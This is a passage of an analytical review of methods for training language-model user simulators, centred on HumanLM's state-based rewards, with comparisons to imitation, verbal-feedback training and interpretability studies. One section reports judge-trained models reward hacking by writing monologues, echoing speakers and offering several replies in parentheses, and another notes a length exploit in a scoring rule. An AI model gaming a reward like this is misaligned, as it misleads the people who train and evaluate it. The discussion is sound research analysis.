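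Suppose the commenter rents her flat and is blunt, with angry emojis, about housing policy, but sarcastic about everything else. If most of her past comments concern housing, "she answers announcements bluntly, with emojis" fits them nearly as well as "she is blunt about things that affect her". The two explanations predict different replies when the next announcement is about trains.

The profiles in Wu and colleagues' data may contain a cue even more like the brake light, because they list each person's most frequent words. For someone with only four comments, the list would draw on the same comments that SFT trains the model to predict. Unless each profile leaves out the reply being predicted, copying words from the profile works better in training than it will on a new video. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but it would produce the failure that Wu and colleagues describe.

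Causal confusion isn't specific to likelihood. A model that learns to describe the commenter's manner as "blunt" can also base that description on the wrong feature of the context, and a judge that sees only her housing comments will reward it. With state targets, though, the model doesn't have to reproduce some misleading cues, such as emojis.

De Haan and colleagues propose intervening, either by letting the imitator act and observing the results, or by asking the expert what to do in situations chosen to distinguish between the possible explanations. The second option needed far fewer questions than the standard method of consulting an expert. For a user simulator, that would mean showing the commenter an announcement about trains and asking for her reply. We would learn more about why she is blunt from that one reply than from ten more about housing.

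## Rewarding inferred states instead of wording: HumanLM

In HumanLM, Wu and colleagues train a model both to describe a person's latent states and to write the reply. An LLM judge rewards each description for how well it fits the ground-truth reply. They start from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight assistant model that is small by current standards.

### Six states for every reply

Let $S(y)$ be all the latent states that a reply $y$ expresses. The ideal simulated reply $\hat y$ has $S(\hat y) = S(y)$. Nobody can list everything in $S(y)$, so Wu and colleagues approximate it with short descriptions along six dimensions. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the commenter who wrote "well, what a promising start".

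| Dimension | What the model has to describe | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | Ministers promise more than they deliver |
| Goal | What she is trying to do with the comment | Make fun of the minister |
| Value | What she thinks should matter | Being honest about costs |
| Stance | Her agreement or disagreement with a named target | Strongly disagrees with the policy |
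| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation with the minister |
| Communication | Her tone and how she structures the message | Sarcastic, one line, no reasons |

The model must say what a stance or emotion is about. "Strongly agrees" is incomplete without what the person agrees with. This requirement addresses much of the concern that a judge might reward disagreement without checking what it is about.

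For the distinctions in their list, Wu and colleagues cite Rao and Georgeff's work on rational software agents, which separates beliefs from goals, and Davies and Harré's positioning theory, which describes how people place themselves in social interaction. They also cite Levelt's model of speech and research on how emotions arise when people appraise a situation. Each distinction has a respectable source, but the sources belong to different theories, none of which includes this set of six.

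The dimensions also overlap, since the commenter's mockery could appear under goal, communication and perhaps emotion. Her general beliefs hardly appear in a five-word comment, but the judge still has to find at least one key point about them.

### Why one overall score isn't enough

Suppose the judge's key points for her comment are that she opposes the policy and that she mocks it. A simulated reply of "bad idea" expresses the opposition but not the mockery, while a sarcastic remark about the policy's opponents is mocking but takes the wrong side. Both score 0.5, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If the other replies in the group score lower, training reinforces each reply's mistake along with the part it got right. If every reply in the group scores 0.5, training changes nothing.

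HumanLM separates these signals by using separate prompts, with the same profile and context, for the person's stance, their emotion, each of the other states, and the reply. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A description with the wrong stance therefore scores lower than one with the right stance, and mistakes about tone don't obscure the difference.

The judge also sees the competing answers together. It extracts the key points once and scores every answer against them. Wu and colleagues do this because judges that see blunt and sarcastic descriptions separately give them the same perfect score. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) reuses the scoring rule for political comments but loses this advantage because its judge scores each simulated comment separately.

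With $K$ key points and a match value $m_i$ for each, the judge's score is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ C - P)\big), \qquad C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i$$

The coverage $C$ falls when the answer leaves something out, and the penalty $P$ rises when it adds something unsupported, so together they test both directions of $S(\hat y) = S(y)$. A match of 0.4 to 0.6 means that the answer is vague but leans the right way, and 0 means that it misses or reverses the point. Moderate speculation adds a penalty of 0.4 to 0.6. Replies also lose points if they are much longer than the real one, and score 0 if they merely copy the context.

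A model can exploit this rule by writing very little. With three key points, a short reply that gets one exactly right and adds nothing scores 0.33, while a fuller reply that gets two right but speculates about the person's reasons might score 0.67 − 0.4 = 0.27. As this arithmetic would predict, *OdysSim* (2026) reports having to prevent "short-response collapse" on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Long replies sometimes score well too. Wang and colleagues, who adapted the rule for their study of Turing-test rewards, found that GPT-5 scored notably high on Reddit comments, and they suspect that its wordy replies covered more of the key points.

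### One comment from context to reward

The Hugging Face page for the released model, *humanlm-opinion*, gives a worked example. It uses a post from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The poster owns over 400 bottles of perfume and started collecting as a teenager with a job making burritos. A niece has stolen some of the perfume, and the poster asks whether it is wrong to demand repayment from her or her parents. The model must imitate the parent of a middle-school child. According to the profile, this parent thinks that relatives should earn their privileges, is occasionally sarcastic, and uses exclamation points in most replies.

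Before replying, the model writes a reasoning trace that lists the parent's concern with accountability and boundaries and their use of exclamation points and short sentences. The trace ends with the inference that the parent would want the niece to face consequences. The reply begins "NTA! She took a risk" (NTA means the poster is not in the wrong). It adds that the poster has every right to the money, that "kids make mistakes" is no excuse, and that the niece is lucky the police aren't involved.

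The published trace mentions the exclamation points but not the occasional sarcasm, and the reply is fairly earnest. It also contains the reasoning that because the poster wants a verdict, "the response should validate their stance". An assistant would agree with someone for that reason, but commenters on this forum are free to tell posters they are wrong, and some go there for that purpose.

The page doesn't include what the parent wrote, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose the parent wrote "NTA! Sounds like the burrito place is hiring." The judge might extract two key points: the parent sides with the poster, and the parent jokes that the niece should get a job. The model's reply would get 1.0 for the verdict and perhaps 0.1 for the joke, so its coverage would be 0.55. A penalty of 0.3 for the reply's length and its remark about the police would leave a reward of 0.25.

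When the prompt asks for the stance, all four samples might agree that the poster deserves repayment. They earn about the same reward, and there is little to learn. The samples for communication could differ much more:

| Sampled description | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, makes one joke at the niece's expense | 0.9 | 1.68 |
| Blunt, gives a verdict with little explanation | 0.3 | −0.15 |
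| Supportive, gives reasons one by one | 0.1 | −0.76 |
| Empathetic, tells a personal story | 0.1 | −0.76 |

Training makes the model more likely to describe this parent as sarcastic in similar contexts. But the real reply is only one sample of what the parent could have written, and on another day the parent might have been earnest.

A better description of a person's states doesn't guarantee a better reply. The model learns to describe the states under separate prompts, while the prompt for writing a reply is the same for every method and doesn't ask for the six states one by one. Training makes a trace more or less likely only together with the reply that follows it. Wu and colleagues rely on the model to apply what it learned from describing states to writing replies. They report that the traces mention states from all six dimensions, and illustrate this with three case studies.

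### The Humanual benchmark

To compare HumanLM with the alternatives, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, Humanual, from six public sources.

| Dataset | What people are writing | People | Replies | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos | 10,900 | 43,273 | 35 |
| Book | Amazon reviews | 209 | 40,136 | 256 |
| Opinion | Comments on "Am I the Asshole?" posts | 4,567 | 45,716 | 62 |
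| Politics | Responses to political blog posts on Medium | 5,303 | 50,273 | 75 |
| Chat | Messages to ChatGPT | 4,801 | 29,334 | 92 |
| Email | Emails from the Enron archive | 399 | 7,577 | 64 |

Wu and colleagues sort the posts in each dataset by date, train on the first 90% and test on the last 8%. The people in the test set also appear in the training data, but the contexts are new, so this is a reasonable test of whether habits carry over. The news dataset averages four replies per person, which is puzzling because they say they kept only people with at least 10 to 20, depending on the dataset.

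The main competitors all start from the same 8B model:

- the untrained model, with and without reasoning before it replies;
- SFT on the real replies;
- SFT-think, which also learns to produce reasoning traces that GPT-5-mini wrote after seeing the real replies;
- GRPO and GRPO-think, which use the judge's score for the reply as the only reward, without and with reasoning.

HumanLM had the best reply scores on all six datasets. In relative terms, it beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3%, GRPO-think by 17%, and the untrained model with reasoning by 38%. On Reddit opinions, it beat GRPO-think by only 7.6%. All of the scores are low. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, so a 16% gain is about two points.

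The scores for the states are higher. This table averages them over the six dimensions.

| | News | Book | Opinion | Politics | Chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.9 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 25.5 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 9.4 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| SFT | 6.2 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 24.8 |
| SFT-think | 9.5 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 24.4 |
| GRPO | 9.7 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 11.4 | 26.2 |
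| GRPO-think | 11.3 | 29.4 | 33.4 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 26.4 |
| HumanLM | 12.7 | 29.5 | 35.5 | 18.4 | 10.8 | 28.4 |

SFT usually makes the model worse at expressing what people think. On Reddit opinions, the SFT model scores 22.7 on stance, the untrained model 38.8 and HumanLM 49.9. HumanLM also has the highest communication score on every dataset, although several of the margins are under one point. On news, its largest advantage over SFT is in communication, where it scores 13.9 and SFT scores 4.2. The communication results are the best evidence in the paper that state alignment helps with more than matching a person's stance, because communication is the dimension closest to manner.

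The exception is chat, where SFT beats the untrained model and plain GRPO beats HumanLM. An assistant model has had little training in writing as the user, so it may benefit more from real users' messages. Many messages to a chatbot also just ask for something, and every method's stance score on chat is below 7.

Wu and colleagues write that HumanLM has the highest score on 80% of the latent states, but in their detailed tables it ranks first on 27 of 36, or 75%, counting a tie as first.

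### How much of the gain comes from the states?

The comparison with SFT changes several things at once. One is that HumanLM and the GRPO models are trained on the scoring rule used in the test, while the SFT model is not. Wu and colleagues use different judges for training (GPT-5-mini) and testing (Claude Haiku 4.5), and Gemini 3 Pro ranked the models in the same order on political comments. This makes it unlikely that HumanLM has only learned one judge's quirks. But a different judge with the same instructions still rewards the same things, and a test that scores matches disadvantages a model that has learned how much people vary.

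SFT-think trains on the same real replies as SFT, with the same kind of objective, but its state scores average 17.9 across the six datasets, compared with 14.1 for SFT. The untrained model that reasons scores at the same level as SFT-think. Much of SFT's lower score therefore seems to come from replying without first working out what the person thinks, rather than from being trained to imitate real replies.

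GRPO-think is the fairest comparison because it also reasons before replying and trains on the same rule for scoring replies. It averages 21.1 on the states, and HumanLM averages 22.6. HumanLM scores 4.6 points above the untrained model with reasoning; about 3.2 of those points come from reinforcement learning on the reply alone, and 1.4 from rewarding the states. HumanLM's average relative gain over GRPO-think is about 8% on the states, which only HumanLM trains on, and 17% on the replies, which both train on. If better states fully explained the better replies, one might expect the larger gain to be on the states.

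Wu and colleagues offer another explanation based on checkpoints saved during training. GRPO-think's state scores stayed within a narrow range, which they interpret as the model being stuck. HumanLM's range was 23% wider for state scores and 104% wider for reply scores. Separate rewards may help the model try a wider range of replies, though the scores would also range more widely if HumanLM improved more. Wu and colleagues also report that, on Reddit opinions, the goal and stance scores correlate most strongly with the reply score. The same kind of judge produces all these scores, so some of the correlation may come from the judge.

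On embedding similarity, which doesn't depend on a judge, HumanLM averages 45.7, compared with 43.7 for GRPO-think and 42.5 for the untrained model with reasoning. More than half of HumanLM's lead over GRPO-think comes from chat, the only dataset where its states aren't the best. HumanLM also has the same score, 46.21, on chat and Reddit opinions, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Simulators can learn inferred states without reinforcement learning. Naous and colleagues used only SFT to teach theirs the private verdicts, with examples written by Gemini. Compared with SFT on the messages alone, this helped the simulators predict people's words, lowering perplexity at all three model sizes (from 3.30 to 3.11 for the largest). But they became slightly worse at criticising the assistant when the real user did, a choice that is closer to stance. For the largest model, the F1 score for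 this fell from 73.8 to 69.9, mainly because it missed more of the real criticisms.

### What people thought of the replies

In Wu and colleagues' live study, 111 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk answered questions about their values and how they communicate, then wrote a reply of at least 40 words to a Reddit post. They each compared their reply with three simulated ones, from HumanLM, GRPO-think and the untrained model with reasoning. HumanLM's reply was judged the most similar by 46 participants (41.4%), compared with 34 (30.6%) for the untrained model and 31 (27.9%) for GRPO-think.

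The study left out SFT, so it doesn't test the claim in the paper's title that state alignment beats response imitation. GRPO-think did no better than the untrained model, although the judge had preferred it. A difference of three wins could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that people notice what the reply reward improves. HumanLM's lead over the untrained model is modest. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.056.

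The procedure may have favoured HumanLM a little. Before seeing the simulated replies, participants described their own reply's stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style. This meant they had just thought about their reply in HumanLM's categories when they judged similarity.

The paper also gives two conflicting figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who rated HumanLM's reply as close to their own. The lower figure is probably right, because 62 of 111 people is 55.9% and no whole number of people out of 111 gives 68.6%. The abstract for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference where Wu and colleagues presented the work, reports the same 16.3% gain but lists 37 participants instead of 111. Since 111 is three times 37, each person may have replied to three posts, and the study's instructions allow for people who have "done this task before". If so, the 111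 comparisons aren't independent and the p-values are too small. The 37 could also come from an earlier, smaller round.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, had the released HumanLM model play a user with a task to complete over several turns with a chatbot. Only 1.4% of its conversations passed as human with any of three detectors, compared with 50.2% for UserLM-8B, a simulator made by SFT on real chats. The comparison puts HumanLM at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues had released only the version for Reddit opinions. Still, its pass rate was close to that of ordinary small assistants told to act as a user (2.6% and 2.8%), and it used a median of 315 words for each piece of the task it conveyed, compared with 34 for real people. Training on Reddit users' states didn't stop it from writing like an assistant in a new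 setting.

### Feedback in words

HumanLM replaces one score with several, but a communication score of 0.3 doesn't show whether the reply was too polite or too long. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the judge write a critique as well as give a score. Their model, Ditto, writes a draft, which the judge scores and critiques. The model then tries again with the critique in its prompt, and the judge scores the second attempt.

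GRPO compares drafts and second attempts in a single group. Suppose two drafts both say "bad idea" and score 0.5, and the critique is that this commenter would mock the minister. The second attempts are sarcastic and score 0.9 and 0.7. If GRPO compared the two drafts only with each other, they would provide no training signal because their scores are tied. In the combined group, each draft has an advantage of −0.9, and the second attempts have advantages of 1.5 and 0.3.

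The update then treats the second attempts as if the model had written them without the critique, so the model learns to be sarcastic from the start and needs no feedback after training. A further GRPO update compares only the second attempts, so that the model also gets better at using critiques. If the judge knows the real reply, a very detailed critique could let the second attempt reproduce it, and training would drift back towards imitation.

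Sun and colleagues trained and tested Ditto on ten tasks, including simulating users, predicting fictional characters' decisions and negotiating a sale. The table gives the overall average and the results for the three tasks closest to imitating real people.

| | Untrained | GRPO | Ditto | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorBench (playing the user in a conversation) | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
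| UserLLM (writing one user message) | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |
| TwinVoice (picking the reply that fits a person's style) | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 | 0.663 |

As with HumanLM, ordinary reinforcement learning provides most of the improvement, here about three quarters, and the critiques add the rest. The critiques help most on TwinVoice, where plain GRPO hardly helped. Sun and colleagues tested only 100 cases per task, so differences of a few points may be noise, but a 14-point difference is less likely to be.

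The negotiation task is the clearest example of how a single reward can hide a decline in one of its parts. Its judge scores several things, including whether the simulated person reaches the goal and keeps private information secret. Plain GRPO combines these scores into one reward, and secret-keeping got worse during training. Ditto preserved it much better, because a critique can mention a leaked secret even when the overall score is good. The critiques also changed as the model improved. Early in training, they described a simulated seller as dismissive and never steering the buyer towards a deal. By step 100, they were about overcomplicated bonus schemes.

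These results don't show whether critiques work better than separate rewards for states. HumanLM, one of the models compared with Ditto, scored 0.481 on MirrorBench, below Ditto's untrained starting model. But Ditto had trained on 1,024 examples of each task, and HumanLM on none. A fair test would be to train the same model both ways on Humanual's comments and compare the replies.

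## Whether predicting a person's words teaches a model what the person means

HumanLM rewards a model separately for describing a person's stance, emotion and manner. This reward is unnecessary if a model has to work these things out anyway to predict what the person will write. Before HumanLM, linguists and computer scientists were already debating the more general question of whether a system that sees only text can learn what people mean by it.

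### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model can't learn what people mean just by predicting their words. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding an expression is recovering the intent from it. They reason that a system trained only on form can't learn this relation because its training data contains the expressions but not the intents.

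In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

The octopus handles small talk well. It has never seen a coconut or a rope, so when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to messages with similar words. Finally, A is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer wouldn't have helped, because people keep forming new intents and no stock of remembered exchanges covers them all.

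The octopus is a user simulator, since it imitates one person from that person's past replies. Its answer about the catapult shows the risk of doing this. A accepts the compliment because A supplies its meaning, but the real B might have thought the catapult was a terrible idea.

The best reply to Bender and Koller is that a simulator needs less than they ask for. It only has to write what B would write, which doesn't require recognising a coconut or building a catapult. B's messages reveal some of B's opinions. If B complained about A's last three inventions, B will probably complain about the fourth, and the octopus could learn that pattern from text alone. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", which may be enough to predict B's replies.

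The bear example also no longer works well as a test. When Bender and Koller gave its message to GPT-2, the model answered "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current assistants give usable advice. This doesn't refute their argument as stated, because current models also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system might learn some meaning from data beyond form.

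Their argument doesn't favour HumanLM either. The judge that identifies a commenter's stance is also given only text, so if words alone can't reveal intent, the judge can't detect it. Phan and colleagues collected users' own reports of why they wrote something, which come closer to supplying that intent.

### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defends the opposite view, starting from how text comes about. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms a communicative intention $I$ that fits them, and expresses it in an utterance $U$:

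$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$

The training data contain only text, $U$. But a document usually has one writer, so its early words are evidence about that writer, whose beliefs and aims affect the later words. To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would think. Few such people appear in its training data, so it can't just repeat what most people write about rutabagas.

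Andreas demonstrates the idea with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activations. After the fifth token of an unseen article, the classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time.

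That accuracy is probably close to the best possible. If each proposition is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything will open with five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen. Those openings can't be told apart from a more consistent author's, which limits accuracy to about 98%. Andreas also steered the network by starting it from the average activations for the first type of author. It then wrote that author's propositions 89% of the time.

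A larger example suggests that models trained on real text also distinguish between kinds of writers. Andreas describes an experiment with questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included facts about the questions, so the model already had some of the right answers and gave them more often when imitating someone who would answer correctly.

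Prediction teaches a model about a hidden state only to the extent that the state changes the words, which weakens this argument. In the encyclopedia, everybody is sincere, so people with different beliefs write different things. Suppose some authors instead sarcastically asserted only propositions from the set they rejected. Their articles would look exactly like those of sincere believers, and no amount of training on the articles would teach a model to tell the two groups apart.

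People who are being sarcastic usually make it clear. Someone who writes "what a promising start" and means the opposite may add "can't wait for the next delay", which a supporter wouldn't write. A model can predict the second sentence more easily if it has understood the first, but a five-word comment has no second sentence to reveal the sarcasm.

Andreas also warns that models often learn the wrong hidden variables when nobody labels them, because several explanations fit the same text. As one remedy, Andreas suggests annotating a small number of documents with their writers' beliefs and goals. Wu and colleagues do something similar, with a judge as the annotator. One can therefore accept that prediction teaches a model a good deal about people and still want to reward it for getting their mental states right.

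### Sentiment, party and emotion inside the models

The encyclopedia is artificial, but a similar result had already appeared in real text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict each byte, roughly a character, from the ones before it. The training data did not include the star ratings, but one of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all the units together.

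The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive or negative extreme, most of the generated reviews had the matching sentiment, although one that was meant to be negative begins "Great little item".

This is good evidence that predicting characters can teach a model something about a writer's attitude. But reviews are an easy case because they have one obvious target, so sentiment and stance are nearly the same. A sentiment scale is also unsuited to sarcasm. *Beyond the Literal* (2026), a study of how models interpret memes, found that a single positive-to-negative scale gives sarcasm and sincere praise the same label. To tell them apart, a model has to represent the contrast between the feeling expressed and the feeling intended.

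Later studies have looked for more specific attitudes. For *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), researchers ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations as input. At its best the probe had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that, given one tweet from each party, it would rank the two correctly about 94.5% of the time. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares this model with the version from before its assistant training and concludes that this training left the partisan structure intact. The structure therefore probably comes from predicting text. But the two parties tweet about different subjects in different words, so the probe may rely partly on topic. Knowing someone's party also doesn't establish their stance on a specific issue, such as a particular bus lane.

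The most detailed work concerns emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters feeling that emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all the stories. This gave them a direction in the model's activations for each emotion.

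These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing one character of the message raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. This made no clear difference in the model's early layers, but the "terrified" direction became much more active in later layers. Both versions were cheerful, so a model that tracked only tone would not have detected the danger.

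Sofroniew and colleagues also found different directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other participant's emotion. The same directions worked for a human, an AI assistant and two people with generic names. This arrangement would help a model that has to predict both sides of a dialogue, as well as a user simulator.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about emotion probes and recommends changing the activations to see whether the output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this and shifted the emotional content of the model's text. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports successful steering in several languages.

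According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), even steering doesn't show that a model has emotions of its own. The model may have inherited concepts of fear and anger from human text and use them to predict more text. This objection mostly supports using such a model as a user simulator, because a simulator has to represent the user's anger but doesn't have to be angry itself.

The limits matter more for imitating a particular person. The emotion directions mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of what a speaker feels, using dialogues in which some speakers hid their emotions. Their probe identified the hidden emotion from fifteen options 76% of the time. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented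 dialogues. Instead of keeping a lasting record, the model may look back at earlier text when a speaker's emotion becomes relevant. They did find a representation of "deflected" emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry, much like the furious customer who sends a cold, correct email.

None of these studies shows a model representing one person's habit of sarcasm. The closest work on non-literal language is about metaphor. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) compares a model's activations for phrases such as "the skin is dry" and "the wit is dry", and locates where the model encodes the difference. Changing the activations there can make the model's writing more literal or more metaphorical. Sarcasm may be harder to find this way, because the same words, such as "what a promising start", can be sincere or sarcastic.

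### Likelihood against a judge, on the same dialogues

Gandhi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly on DailyDialog, a collection of short two-person conversations that people wrote to represent everyday life. Splitting each conversation at every turn gave 76,052 training examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the next turn. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, using either a judge's reward or the likelihood of the real reply, and tried each method with and without reasoning before the reply.

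The judge gave up to one point for similarity of meaning to the real reply and up to one for including all its relevant information. GRPO then compared sixteen replies to each prompt. Likelihood training without reasoning is ordinary SFT. With reasoning it is more complicated, because the data contain real replies but no record of what anyone was thinking. Gandhi and colleagues treat the reasoning $z$ as a latent variable. The probability of the real reply $y$ in context $x$ is then an average over everything the model might have thought first, and they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm:

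$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Suppose the model has two equally likely trains of thought about a sick child, and the real reply has a probability of 0.2 after one and 0.002 after the other. The average probability is 0.101, with a logarithm of −2.29. The bound averages the logarithms instead and gives −3.91. Training raises the bound by making the real reply more probable after each train of thought and by making the more helpful train of thought more common. It uses no judge and rewards reasoning only for making the person's actual words easier to predict. As with SFT, training heavily penalizes ruling out a reply that the person might give, so the reasoning has to leave room for more than one.

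The table gives the mean log-probability of real replies that the models hadn't trained on, and how often people preferred a model's reply to the real one.

| Training | Log-probability of real reply | Win rate against real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

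If these are averages per token, as seems likely, SFT reduced perplexity from about 35 to 5.6, and likelihood training with reasoning reduced it to 3.5. Training on the judge's reward made real replies less probable than they were before training. Adding reasoning improved the results of likelihood training but made those of judge training much worse. The figure of −10.2 may exaggerate the damage if Gandhi and colleagues measured it after a single chain of thought, since a model that has already planned one reply gives any other a very low probability. The win rates don't have this problem, and the judge-trained models never won.

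Meanwhile, the judge's scores kept rising, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without. The models were reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted. They wrote long monologues, repeated what the other speaker had just said, asked needless questions and used parentheses to offer several replies at once. When Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the models found others.

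The scoring rule helps to explain this. Unlike HumanLM's rule, neither criterion directly penalises additions, so a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to include what the person said. The judge was also weak, because it was the same 3B model that Gandhi and colleagues were training. They report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. They also left intent and style out of the reward because judges' ratings of them agreed poorly with people's. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using a small judge to reward similarity, but much weaker evidence against using a good judge to reward states.

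The gains from likelihood training are better supported, although the human study was small. Two annotators each compared 100 replies per model with the real ones, giving 200 judgements per model. The gap between SFT and likelihood training with reasoning is 2.5 points, or five judgements, so it could easily be chance. The annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply, which may not be the one closest to what the person meant. A model could therefore score 50% with sensible replies that this speaker would never have given.

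Two examples show what reasoning may add. In the first, a sick child talks to their mother, who really replied that she had better take the child to the doctor. The SFT model wrote "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone, while the model trained with reasoning promised to call the doctor and stay at home. In the second, someone hopes that their runaway cat will come back. The SFT model asked where the cat went, which the speaker had already explained. The reasoning model sympathised and added that it had a cute cat too. The first example is convincing, but the reasoning model's reply in the second is a little tactless. The person who really replied had asked about getting another pet.

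Both SFT replies sound natural but misread the situation, the failure that Wu and colleagues attribute to imitation. But the remedy here was to let the model reason before predicting the same real words, without any labels for intent or emotion. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work for particular people, because the speakers in DailyDialog have no profiles or past comments. The models therefore learned what somebody might say next. Gandhi and colleagues suggest training a model the same way on one person's conversations, but they didn't test it.

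### A simulator trained by imitation alone

Response imitation has also produced a simulator that developers can use. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) created UserLM-8B by fine-tuning a Llama model on the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model takes a broad description of what the user wants, writes the user's messages and determines when to stop. The table compares it with GPT-4o instructed to write like a user and make occasional typos.

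| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a human wrote it | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to its aim when the assistant suggests another | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

The first and third rows measure wording, which imitation should reproduce well, and the others measure behaviour. UserLM-8B was not rewarded for ending a conversation once its goal was met or for turning down an irrelevant suggestion. It learned to do both by predicting the messages of real users, who do these things. The last row needs some caution, because a simulator that ignored everything the assistant wrote would also pass. UserLM-8B is also given its intent in the description, so the test shows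 that it can keep to an intent but not that it can predict one.

The choice of user simulator changed how capable the assistant looked. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, the GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, and it may be, but no real users attempted these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8B conveyed about 76% of the required information, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and was much more likely to add demands that weren't part of the task. Real users also leave out information and add demands, though perhaps not as often.

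UserLM-8B imitates users in general, so it doesn't show that SFT can capture one person's stance. But the SFT models that did so badly on Wu and colleagues' benchmark may have been held back by starting from an assistant. Naous and colleagues trained user simulators from an assistant and from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and those trained from the base model had lower perplexity.

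Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that base models learn from text by hundreds of millions of people and become a "mixture of voices", while assistant training narrows them towards one helpful voice. Across seven model families and five collections of conversations, Kang found that base models fitted real people's messages better than assistants did. *Flipping the Dialogue* reports the opposite for Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning, perhaps because base models have had little training on the chat format. This disadvantage disappears after fine-tuning. SFT from a base model might therefore have scored better on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but they didn't test this.

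## Whether intent can be read back from the text

HumanLM needs a judge that can infer what people meant from what they wrote. If the judge labels a sarcastic "well, what a promising start" as sincere, it rewards the simulator for describing a supporter of the policy. Occasional random errors mostly slow training, because other examples outweigh them. But if the judge regularly labels dry sarcasm as praise, more data won't keep the simulator from learning the same error.

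### How often readers miss sarcasm

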